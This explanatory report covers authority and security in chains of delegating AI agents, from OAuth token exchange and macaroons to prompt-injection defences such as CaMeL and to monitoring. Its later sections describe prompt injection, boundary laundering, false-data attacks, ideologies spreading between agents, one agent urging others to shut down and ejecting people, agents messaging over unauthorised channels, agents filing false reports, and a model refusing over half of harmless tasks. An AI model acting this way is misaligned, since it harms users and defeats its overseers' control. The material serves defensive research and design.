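B has won the job and now needs a way to buy tickets on the manager's behalf. In the easiest but worst method, the manager gives A her password for the airline's website, A passes it to B, and B passes it to C. Because the password is correct, the airline sells the tickets.

That password gives C far more power than the job requires. C could read about the manager's past trips, change her contact details or book a holiday. She can't take the password back from C alone, because changing it locks out A and B as well. The airline's log also records every purchase under her name, so if the 12 tickets are for the wrong week, nobody can tell from the log whether the mistake was hers, A's, B's or C's.

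An access token is a string that a service issues after a login and then accepts in place of the password. It is an improvement only if it gives less access than the password. If the token carries all the rights of her account and names only her, the manager still has most of the same problems.

Some agents store passwords where the underlying model can't read them. One is Muse, a personal agent Meta launched in September 2026. In its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Meta promises secure storage for passwords, "so Muse can use them without seeing them". This makes it harder for a malicious web page to get a password out of the model. But hiding the password does not limit what the agent can do once it has logged in, and the site still logs its actions under the owner's name.

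### The confused deputy

A program that isn't malicious can still misuse a permission it was properly given. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a case on a shared commercial computer, involving a compiler he called a confused deputy. The compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write to a system folder where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

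B could easily become one. Suppose it books for 40 companies and keeps a token for each company's airline account. A customer at another company asks for three seats and gives the manager's account number, by mistake or on purpose. B has valid authority over that account, so the airline accepts the purchase without anyone having stolen a password or forged a token.

The standard remedy is to make each request carry the permission needed to fulfil it. B should use only the token that came with a task, never one from its own store. The other customer has no token for the manager's account, so his request fails.

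This remedy doesn't help when the misleading instruction appears within the task the token is for. If a fare page contains a prompt injection to buy business-class seats, C already holds the right token, and the damage depends on how narrow that token is.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. An authorisation server, which handles logins and permissions, issues a token to the app, and the calendar service accepts it. OAuth's basic form covers one user and one app. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693, add a way to swap one token for another as work moves along a chain. For the trip, it could work like this:

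1. The manager logs in to her company's authorisation server and approves A. The server issues a token with her as the subject and A as the actor.
2. A sends B the contract and a token that is valid only at B, so B can't use it to buy anything directly.
3. B sends the server two tokens. The "subject token" is the one from A, and it identifies the person whose rights are at stake. The "actor token" proves B's own identity. B also names the service where it wants to use the new token and the permission it needs.
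4. The server checks both tokens against its own rules. A subject token can include a field called "may_act", which names the party allowed to act next, so the server can confirm that this party is B.
5. The server issues B a new token for use at the airline.

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "(the manager's company's server)",
  "aud": "(the airline)",
  "sub": "manager",
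  "scope": "flights.book",
  "exp": "(17:00 on 2 November 2026)",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-B",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
}
```

The manager is still the subject ("sub"), because B is using her rights. The outer "act" entry names the current actor, B, and the one nested inside it names A, which acted earlier. If C made another exchange, the outer entry would name C, with B and then A nested inside it. The airline's log can now record that B bought the tickets for the manager.

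The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the manager. The log then shows only the manager's name again, although the token can at least be limited in scope and short-lived.

When a service decides whether to grant access, Jones and colleagues require it to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The nested entries for earlier actors are "informational only". Once C holds the token, the airline may base its decision on the manager's rights and C's identity, but not on the presence of A or B. An airline that had banned B for past fraud could not use those entries to refuse a purchase that B arranged through C. If A wants a limit to bind C, the limit has to be in the top-level fields of C's token.

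This caution is justified because the standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step, so the airline must rely on the last server for the history. A dishonest B might also submit a subject token from one job with an actor token from another. If the server checks each token but not whether the two belong together, it could sign a history that never happened. The standard also doesn't specify what to do when one agent makes several exchanges and appears in the history several times.

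A chain that crosses company lines also needs agreements about whose server to trust. B belongs to a different company from the manager, so the server at the manager's company must have some way to recognise B. C may be unknown to everyone but B. If a new company in the chain has no such agreement, the exchange stops there.

An exchange also does not automatically narrow a permission. B can ask for a narrower token, but the server's owner decides whether the server requires one. The scope in the example is a label that both the airline and the server recognize. A price limit needs a more detailed field that the airline can interpret.

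### Narrowing a token without asking the server

Attenuation means passing on a narrower permission than one holds. Macaroons, a type of token that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in 2014, let any holder do this without contacting a server.

Macaroons use a keyed hash, a function that turns a text and a secret key into a short code. Anyone who has the key and the text can compute the code again, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Write H(key, text) for this function. Suppose the manager's company has an account with an airline that also sells hotel rooms and car hire, and that the airline keeps a secret key K. The codes for the trip are:

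- s₀ = H(K, "company account, trip 41")
- s₁ = H(s₀, "flights only")
- s₂ = H(s₁, "at most €750 a passenger")
- s₃ = H(s₂, "expires at 17:00 on 2 November")

The airline gives A the identifier "company account, trip 41" with its signature, s₀. A adds the first two restrictions and sends B the text with s₂, leaving out the earlier signatures. B adds the expiry time and sends C the text with s₃. When C buys a ticket, it shows the airline the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃. The airline starts from K, computes all four signatures and compares the last one with s₃. If they match, the airline checks that the purchase meets every restriction.

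C can't remove the expiry time, because the text without it needs the signature s₂, which C has never had and can't work out from s₃. For the same reason, C can't change €750 to €950. C can always add restrictions, but adding "at most €2,000 a passenger" has no effect because the €750 limit still applies.

The protection fails if C obtains an earlier version. A still has s₀, and anyone who copies it can book hotels on the company's account. A macaroon works for whoever holds it, unless a restriction ties it to a particular agent's key.

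The airline also has to understand the restrictions. Its software can check "at most €750 a passenger" but not "everyone must be able to attend the whole meeting", so A still needs the task contract. The macaroon also doesn't control what B does with the passport details, because B can copy them without asking the airline for anything.

A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each purchase. C can buy a thirteenth and a fourteenth ticket while keeping each one under €750. If B gives copies of the macaroon to two agents, each of them might buy all 12. To enforce the €9,000 budget, somebody has to keep count of what every holder has spent. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for checking the authority of people and agents that does this before a purchase goes through. The protocol reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit,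 then issues a credential that works once. The reservation is a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous purchases can't both use the last €750.

The airline needs the key K to check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can create macaroons. This is fine when an airline issues and checks its own tokens. It would be reckless if the manager's company issued one token for use at 30 airlines, because each airline could forge tokens that the others would accept.

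Biscuits, a newer format, avoid this with public-key signatures. The company signs the first block of the token with its private key, as B's owner does with an agent card. Any airline can check that signature with the public key but can't use the key to issue tokens. The token also contains a temporary private key. To add a restriction, A signs a new block with the temporary key and replaces that key with a fresh one for B to use.

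| | OAuth token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | The server, when asked | Any holder | Any holder |
| Who can check it | Services that trust the server | Whoever has the secret key | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Does it show who passed it on? | Yes, but only the current actor counts | No | Not by default |

The last row matters to the manager because a macaroon can prove that C may spend at most €750 a passenger without showing that it came through A and B. To find out who used her authority, she needs named actors in addition to the restrictions.

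### Taking a permission back

If the manager calls off the trip at 2 p.m. and withdraws A's permission, C may still be able to buy tickets. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-off event, so C's token may keep working after the token it was exchanged for stops working. Servers can pass on the cancellation, but the standard leaves this to whoever builds them.

Signed tokens are hard to revoke because of their main advantage, which is that the airline can check a signature without contacting the manager's company. This makes purchases fast and lets them continue when the company's server is down. But the signature also stays valid after the manager changes her mind.

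The usual compromise is to make tokens expire quickly. If C's tokens last an hour and the manager cancels at a random moment, C can keep buying for another 30 minutes on average. Five-minute tokens cut this to two and a half minutes, but C then needs 12 tokens an hour, and a short server outage stops its work.

The airline could instead check the token with the server every time. *Provable Authority* takes roughly this approach and requires current evidence of authority whenever somebody relies on it. These checks take time, though, and show the server where and when each agent uses its permission. C can search fares with a token that the airline checks on its own, because an unnecessary search does little harm. But before C spends €8,640 on non-refundable tickets, the airline should check with the server that the permission is still valid.

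With macaroons, the airline can block the identifier for trip 41. This stops every copy, including A's, which is right if the trip is cancelled but too broad if B only wants to replace C with another agent. To replace only C, B must already have put a unique label on C's copy as an extra restriction, so that the airline can block just that label.

None of these methods recovers the passport details that C has already received or cancels a ticket that it bought at 1.59 p.m.

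### What researchers and standards bodies propose

Most proposals build on OAuth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) lists three things that an outside party should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is trying to do. In the paper's design, one token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has delegated to it. The paper compares this with how a calendar app gets access to a calendar today, but argues that an agent's autonomy calls for more care.

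In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a white paper on identity for AI agents. It concluded that existing standards work reasonably well when one organisation runs the agents, the tools and the logins, but are much weaker when a chain of agents spans several companies. It recommended that agents act under their own names with delegated authority instead of impersonating their users. The trip involves a chain of this weaker kind once A hires B.

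The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in February 2026 with a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards and asked for comments, so the paper isn't binding. Under MCP-I, a project separate from the core MCP, agents would present signed credentials that identify them and show who authorised them.

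People have also responded to the gaps in the nested "act" entries with a series of drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the token exchange standard. Anyone can submit a draft there, and it lapses after about six months unless its authors renew it. A draft therefore shows that somebody is working on a problem but doesn't show that the IETF has agreed on a solution.

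*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June 2026 draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, defines six ways to record a delegation chain. These differ in how much of the chain the recipient sees, from every agent down to the current one alone, and in whether the agents only declare the chain or the recipient can verify it. Four people at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka wrote the draft, so interest extends well beyond AI companies.

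*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft whose April version was due to expire on 1 November, addresses a more basic problem. Services often have to guess who is acting from the software's registration. The draft distinguishes the registered software, the principal who authorised the action and the actor now using that authority, and it adds a label for the kind of actor. The airline could then tell that the buyer is an AI agent and not an employee of B's company.

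*Provable Authority* checks an agent against the same record of authority that governs the human staff in the principal's company. If the manager moves to a job in which she can no longer approve travel, A should lose its authority to book it. Many companies would find this more useful than a new token format, because they often do a poor job of maintaining the record of who may approve what.

Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and Google has one that records a user's consent to a payment in a signed mandate. Both cover only the checkout, not the whole chain. Of everything described here, only the token exchange standard has been through the IETF's full approval process, and it is also the one that requires the airline to ignore A and B.

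### Amazon and Muse

A dispute between Amazon and Meta shows what happens when a large shop and a popular agent share no method of identification. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse uses the user's credentials to connect to services that offer an interface for software. It operates other services' websites through a browser, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. Amazon asked Meta to exclude its shop from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began to block the agent on the night of 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

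Amazon complained that it had not agreed to Muse's visits, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Muse could also open account pages and order histories when a customer asked. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. The company argued that shopping agents should have the agreement of retailers, just as food delivery apps and online travel agencies normally have the agreement of restaurants and airlines.

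Meta did not respond to requests for comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026), but it has previously said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Muse also asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as purchases, and a second agent, Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. These safeguards address the complaint about credentials and protect the customer from Muse's mistakes, but they don't address the complaint about disclosure because they don't help Amazon recognise Muse.

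Amazon could see that somebody had a customer's login, but it had no reliable way to apply the three tests from South and colleagues: whether this was an AI agent, whether the customer had sent it, and what she had allowed it to do. To a shop, a permitted agent can look much like a criminal's program with a stolen password. Amazon could hardly let Muse make purchases while keeping it out of order histories, because Muse had the customer's full access. Customers who wanted Muse to shop for them got a pop-up citing Amazon's conditions of use.

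Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, sees merit in both companies' positions. Blocking unauthorised software is normal, and he suspects Meta does the same on Instagram and Facebook. But if he asked a human assistant to buy something for him on Amazon, the assistant would do it, and Amazon seemingly couldn't stop it. The comparison is fair for a single purchase but weaker for a service that more than 10 million people had set up by October. Gruber himself expects Amazon to object to Meta's software collecting purchase data on a large scale.

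The courts have settled only part of the question. In 2025 Amazon sued another AI company, Perplexity, over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site, and it won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges held Amazon was unlikely to succeed under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Paypers notes that claims based on contracts and terms of use remain open, and Amazon relied on its terms in its message to Muse's users.

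A shared standard for identifying agents would not have settled the whole dispute, because Muse could carry a signed identity and still skip Amazon's advertisements. Advertising brings in $68.6 billion for Amazon, nearly a tenth of its revenue. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported on 25 November that Meta and Amazon were negotiating, and that search results and advertising were major issues in the talks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that outside agents would have to provide a "fair exchange of value".

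Muse was also unfamiliar to Shopify, but Shopify made a deal with Meta that lets the agent check out at its merchants' stores. Technical uncertainty about Muse therefore can't be the whole reason Amazon blocked it. Without a standard, though, Amazon could only admit an agent with all of a customer's access or shut it out.

### How much an agent should have to reveal

If C identifies itself when it buys tickets, the airline can log the order under C's name. The manager can then trace a wrong purchase to C, and the airline can refuse C's next order without refusing the manager's. C also needs a stable identity to build a reputation.

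But the same identity also lets others track the people behind the agent. If A used one identifier everywhere, airlines, hotels and shops could combine their records and learn where the manager's staff travel and what they buy. The full chain would also show every airline which suppliers the manager's company uses and which agents B hires. B may regard its choice of agents as a trade secret. Prasad and colleagues therefore let an agent disclose only part of the chain, or only the current actor, but the airline then has to trust whoever holds the rest.

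Identification also helps a large shopping site refuse agents that compete with its own, or charge them for entry. Amazon, which has its own shopping agents, has moved to block those of Google, OpenAI and Meta. Amazon can reply that it follows its own rule, because its Buy for Me feature identifies itself to other companies' sites and lets brands opt out. However, a small brand's decision to opt out affects Amazon much less than Amazon's refusal affects a new agent.

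The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. On that reading, an AI company could break those laws by helping a customer use her own account after the site had told the company to stop.

It would be sensible to ask for more identification as the stakes rise. C should be able to look up public fares without naming anyone, as a person can, as long as it doesn't overload the site. To buy a ticket, C should show that it is an AI agent, that a customer authorised it, and that the purchase is within C's limits. The airline doesn't need to know about A or B at that point. The manager's company can keep the full chain, signed at each step, and disclose it in case of fraud or a dispute. This gives up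 a little accountability, since the airline can't screen out a bad agent further up the chain, but it keeps most of the company's affairs private.

The gatekeeping problem would remain. C could prove that a customer had authorised it without naming the company that built it, but a large shop can still require that name before letting C in. No token format can prevent this, so regulators or courts would have to decide when a shop may turn away a customer's agent because of who made it.

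## Containing a hostile or hijacked agent

If text planted on a fare page turns C into a confused deputy, C's identity and token stay valid, and only the token's narrow limits restrict how much money C can waste. But no token limits what C writes in its reply to B. If B's model obeys an instruction in that reply, the attacker gains control of B without ever contacting it.

### Where attacks come from

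Tomašev and colleagues sort threats by whether they come from the delegatee, the delegator or the wider ecosystem. It helps to divide the ecosystem threats further, into planted content and parties that act together:

| Source | What can happen | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Delegatee | It steals data, returns subtly false results, hides a flaw in good work or misleads the AI that checks the work | C keeps the 12 passport numbers |
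| Delegator | It orders something illegal, probes for weaknesses or extracts the delegatee's trade secrets through many small jobs | A rival poses as a customer to work out how B finds its fares |
| Outside content | Planted text redirects an honest agent, and may make it pass the text on | Text on a fare page makes C choose a dearer airline |
| Several parties together | Sellers fix prices, or one owner operates many fake identities | Three booking agents agree not to bid below €740 |

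A hostile C and a hijacked C may send the same reply, so B often can't tell them apart and needs the same protection against both.

Cleaning up web pages would not be enough, because an attack can also enter through an agent's profile or a message from another agent. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers both of these routes, as well as outside material, in 1,356 test cases for six multi-agent systems.

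### Harmful jobs in harmless pieces

An agent that would refuse a harmful job may accept a small part of it. Someone who wants to follow one of the 12 staff could ask one agent which hotels are near the venue, another when the meeting ends and a third when the coaches leave. Each question is ordinary, and as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the harmful purpose may become clear only when somebody puts the answers together.

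Good practice elsewhere in the chain makes this harder to notice. A tells C only the routes, dates and price limit, which protects the staff but prevents C from judging what the trip is for. The task contract has a line for the purpose, but a dishonest delegator can write anything there. A company that saw all of a customer's orders might spot the pattern, but the customer can spread the orders over several companies or use fake identities. If the companies pooled their records to stop him, they could also track everybody else.

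B can still review each customer's orders together and refuse any piece that is dangerous by itself, but these checks leave a gap that no message format closes.

### How often planted instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, success meant that the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. In a delegation chain, the delegator may see only that final answer and so miss the hijacking.

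Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for every model the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

Unlike most real attackers, the contestants knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could read the conversation that led up to it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models are also about a year old. The organisers have repeated the contest with newer ones, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

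Using different models for B and C gives only partial protection. When rerun, the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

### How instructions spread between agents

A model that resists malicious instructions in a web page may still follow them when they come from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model it tested carried out a malicious request when a peer agent made it. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer experiments give more mixed results.

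In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents an ideology and the aim of spreading it. They counted another agent as converted if its final memory file clearly advocated the ideology. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale conservation, spread more widely. In the Gemini trials of AI supremacy, converted agents often changed files to preserve the idea, but they sent a command to the surrounding cloud system in only one of 20 trials.

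The ideas spread less well when they had to pass through an intermediate agent, as they would from C through B to A. Over longer chains, many also became milder. An idea keeps spreading if each convert meets more than 1/p other agents, where p is the probability that a meeting converts the other agent. If p is 10%, each convert has to meet more than ten. B books for 40 companies, so it could spread an idea that would die out if it reached only A.

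The agents became almost completely immune when their standing instructions included a brief warning. Adding one takes almost no effort, so B's owner should include it. But the warning works only if the model follows it, and an attacker can search for text that makes the model ignore it.

The best evidence on live agents is anecdotal. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers probed six agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own machines. One agent adopted a set of rules that an outsider could edit. It later tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the chat server and sent the rules to another agent without being asked.

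The study describes eleven cases and gives no success rates, so it shows that such things happen but not how often. Several attacks failed. One agent repeatedly refused to broadcast malicious instructions to others. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy.

### Treating C's reply as data

Filters and better training make a hijack less likely. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which limits what a hijack can achieve. Its basic idea came from the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal that an agent should use two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on CaMeL, explains how the two models divide the work. A planner reads the trusted request and writes a short program. A reader extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary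 software runs the program and stores the reader's answers, which the planner never sees.

B's planner might write this program before it contacts C:

```python
reply = ask_C("List return fares for the trip supplied", data=trip)
fares = reader(reply, fields=["offer_id", "price_eur", "lands_at"])
suitable = [f for f in fares if f.price_eur <= 750 and f.lands_at <= "09:30"]
ask_C("Hold 12 seats on the offer supplied", data=suitable[0].offer_id)
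```

Suppose C's reply contains 20 fares and an instruction for B to email the passport details to a stranger. The instruction may fool the reader, but the reader can only fill in three fields for each fare. The program has no step that sends email, and nothing in the reply can add one.

This protection can fail when B's program writes to another agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database that contained planted text. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text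 becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into two channels, one for the instruction and one for the data. The recipient's planner receives only the instruction. The software blocks any instruction that depends on something a tool or another agent returned. In the program above, "Hold 12 seats on the offer supplied" is a fixed instruction, and the offer number is sent as data.

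They tested the arrangement on 949 attacks per model, and measured separately how many of 97 ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Model | Attacks that succeed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
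| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent. None succeeded against multi-CaMeL. With CaMeL in each agent, about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded, and all nine involved boundary laundering.

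Multi-CaMeL substantially reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the original CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on a single agent with comparable task performance. In the newer tests, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about half their completed tasks or more. Stronger models had smaller losses. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and on the other 45 its score fell only from 91% to 84%. Across this benchmark and a second one on industrial equipment, multi-CaMeL lowered the two strongest models' scores by between 7 and 21 percentage points.

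For GPT-5.5, the table shows that CaMeL has a large downside and no benefit, since every attack also failed without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only mean the benchmark's attacks are weak. The contest results support their warning, because determined people broke every model they tried. The case for CaMeL therefore depends more on what it makes impossible than on the measured drop in successful attacks.

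Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If no fare meets B's conditions, the last line of the program fails, and B can't change the plan. Some agents also answered a slightly different question from the one they were given, and the program carried on. For example, C might find no fares for 17 November and return fares for the 18th, and B's program doesn't check the date. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that for some tasks, a planner can't choose the next step without looking at the untrusted content.

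B can protect itself from C's replies without C's cooperation. Protecting C from text that B passes on is harder, because C's software must keep instructions and data apart. An A2A message can already put instructions in text and fares in structured data, but B can't see whether C's software then shows both to the same model. Because the strict design makes an agent less flexible, it makes sense for B to use it for the agent that holds the payment token and the passports. A more flexible agent that holds neither can search for fares, as long as B treats its results as data.

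### False facts and labelled data

C can no longer give B orders through its reply, but B still relies on the facts in it. When planning and reading are separated, an injection can't add an action, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), but it can still cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. A fare of €710 might appear as €410, or a flight that lands at noon might appear to land at nine.

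*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of false instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 40.7% when agents settled their plan in advance. CaMeL's separation of planner and reader reduced this to 25.0%, and tracking where data came from reduced it further to 23.1%. Peters-Gill and colleagues used different attacks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but CaMeL is clearly much weaker against false data than against false instructions. B needs another source for any fact that matters, such as the airline's record of the price.

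Labels are more useful for preventing leaks of private data. CaMeL can label each value with its source and permitted recipients, and the software checks these labels before every action. If the passport numbers are labeled "airline only", B's software will not email them to anyone else, even if a hijacked reader has copied them into an innocent-looking field.

But information can leak without anyone copying it. Suppose B's program requests a special meal only if a passenger's private notes mention diabetes. The request contains nothing from the notes, but the caterer can guess what they say. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies cases where CaMeL's software misses such indirect dependencies. CaMeL has a stricter mode that tracks them.

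Strict labels also restrict legitimate work, because almost everything a booking agent handles comes from untrusted sources. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, describes a compromise in which agents may process untrusted data freely and the software blocks that data only at specific dangerous actions. For B, these would be payments and any message that contains passport details.

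### Sandboxes and traffic outside the protocol

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. C's sandbox might allow connections only to B and three airlines. If planted text led C to try to send the passports to a stranger, the connection would fail. But C also couldn't find a cheaper fare on a fourth airline's site.

A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the connections its job requires. C could still send an airline the wrong names or put passport numbers in its reply to B. Shapira and colleagues ran each agent on a separate virtual machine, which kept the agents away from the researchers' computers, but the hijacked agent did its damage through the email and chat accounts it was supposed to use.

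Tomašev and colleagues also propose trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that can prove to an outsider what code they are running. A could demand this proof before releasing the passports. The proof would show that C's owner had not secretly changed the program to keep copies, but C could still be hijacked, because planted text can redirect an unaltered program.

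A protocol governs only the traffic that passes through it. If B and C can both write to the same website or shared folder, they can exchange messages that no contract, token or label covers. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages over an unauthorised channel. A sandbox therefore has to close every route that its owner doesn't monitor. B's owner can do this for B, but has to trust C's owner to have done the same for C.

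## Following the work and checking the result

Sandboxes and narrow tokens limit the damage C can do, but they don't show whether C did its job. At 2.20 p.m. B marks its task as completed and returns a result listing 12 tickets for €8,640. A would get the same message whether B was right, mistaken or lying. To tell these apart, A can monitor the work as it happens, verify the result afterwards, or both.

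### What A can watch

Tomašev and colleagues set out the main choices in monitoring. For A and B they look like this:

| What A decides | Lighter option | More demanding option |
|---|---|---|
| What to follow | The outcome: are there 12 tickets? | The process: which fares B compared and what it has spent so far |
| Where the information comes from | Effects that A can see for itself, such as seats in the airline's records | Status reports from B |
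| How far to look inside B | Only what goes in and comes out | B's reasoning, memory and decision rules |
| How to treat B's private data | B shows everything | B proves a fact about the data without showing them |

Checking only the outcome is enough for a fare search, but it comes too late for a non-refundable purchase. For the purchase, A needs to see part of the process but doesn't need a constant feed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegatee could publish events, for example when it reaches a checkpoint or runs low on resources. The most important checkpoint here is "12 seats on hold", because the contract forbids B to buy anything before then. A can compare the held flights with the meeting time and stop the purchase if they land too late.

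They classify status reports as the more intensive option and warn that observed effects can be imprecise. But a status report is still B's account. If B's software wrongly records a seat as held, every update will repeat the mistake, while the airline's records will not. A does best to use B's updates to decide when to check the airline's records, and to rely on those records for what happened.

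Reading B's reasoning can reveal an honest mistake, such as taking "the 17th" to mean December 17th. It is less reliable for catching a dishonest agent, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. B's owner may also refuse to share the reasoning, since it could reveal how B finds cheap fares.

A zero-knowledge proof can get around such secrecy by showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. B could prove that the fare it chose was the lowest of 40 on its list and keep the other 39 secret, though the proof wouldn't show that the list was complete. More simply, a service that both sides trust could read B's raw records and send A only a progress summary with the names removed.

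### Reports about an agent that A can't see

A can monitor B because they have a contract. A has no contract with C, so C has no duty to answer A's questions. C may also use a different monitoring system, and B may not want A to find out that C is its supplier.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that reports travel up the chain of delegation. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then C signs a statement about its work, B checks the work, and B sends A its own signed report with C's statement attached. A checks how well B checks C instead of checking C directly.

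In their example, B's report contains the name of the subtask, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A can do very little with a score of 0.87 unless it knows how B arrived at it. Prakash adds a more useful field to the LLM Delegate Protocol, which records how somebody checked a result: not at all, by the agent itself, by another agent, with a tool or by a person. It comes with references to the evidence and a list of the agents that handled the work. B's report could combine these ideas:

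```json
{
  "task": "trip-41-flights",
  "reporter": "agent-B",
  "claim": "12 tickets issued",
  "verification_status": "tool_verified",
  "evidence": ["(airline ticket number for each passenger)"],
  "checked_at": "2026-11-02T14:18:00Z",
  "attached_report": {
    "task": "trip-41-flights",
    "reporter": "agent-C",
    "claim": "12 tickets bought",
    "verification_status": "self_verified",
    "signature": "(C's signature)"
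  },
  "signature": "(B's signature)"
}
```

If the signatures are valid, A knows that B vouched for the whole report and that C made the statement inside it. Neither B nor C can credibly deny this later. The task name also prevents B from attaching a statement that C made about some other trip.

But C may have signed something false, and B may have written "tool verified" without running a tool. B could also leave out an earlier message in which C warned that three names didn't match the passports. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for verifying the replies of commercial AI services, Song (2026) objects to signed receipts for this reason, since the provider that issues the receipt is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

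Tomašev and colleagues propose that a third party certify B's monitoring. A certificate shows that B had a sound procedure when the certifier inspected it, but not that B followed it on a later job. A can test this by checking some jobs at their source, without relying on B. If A rechecks one job in ten at random and B has sent false reports about ten jobs, A has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one. That may deter B if the penalty for false reports is heavy enough, but it doesn't help the staff on a trip that A didn't recheck.

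### Three ways to check 12 tickets

For the flights, A can trust B's signature, look at C's signed statement as well, or ask the airline:

| Check | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's signature | A fraction of a second of computing | An impostor, or a message that someone altered on the way | Any false or mistaken claim by B |
| C's signed statement | About the same, but B must reveal C, and A needs C's public key | B inventing a purchase, or reporting 12 tickets when C signed for nine | A mistake by C, or a lie that B and C agree on |
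| The airline's records | Up to 12 lookups, with each passenger's name and booking reference | Missing tickets, misspelt names, wrong dates | Whether the flights suit the meeting |

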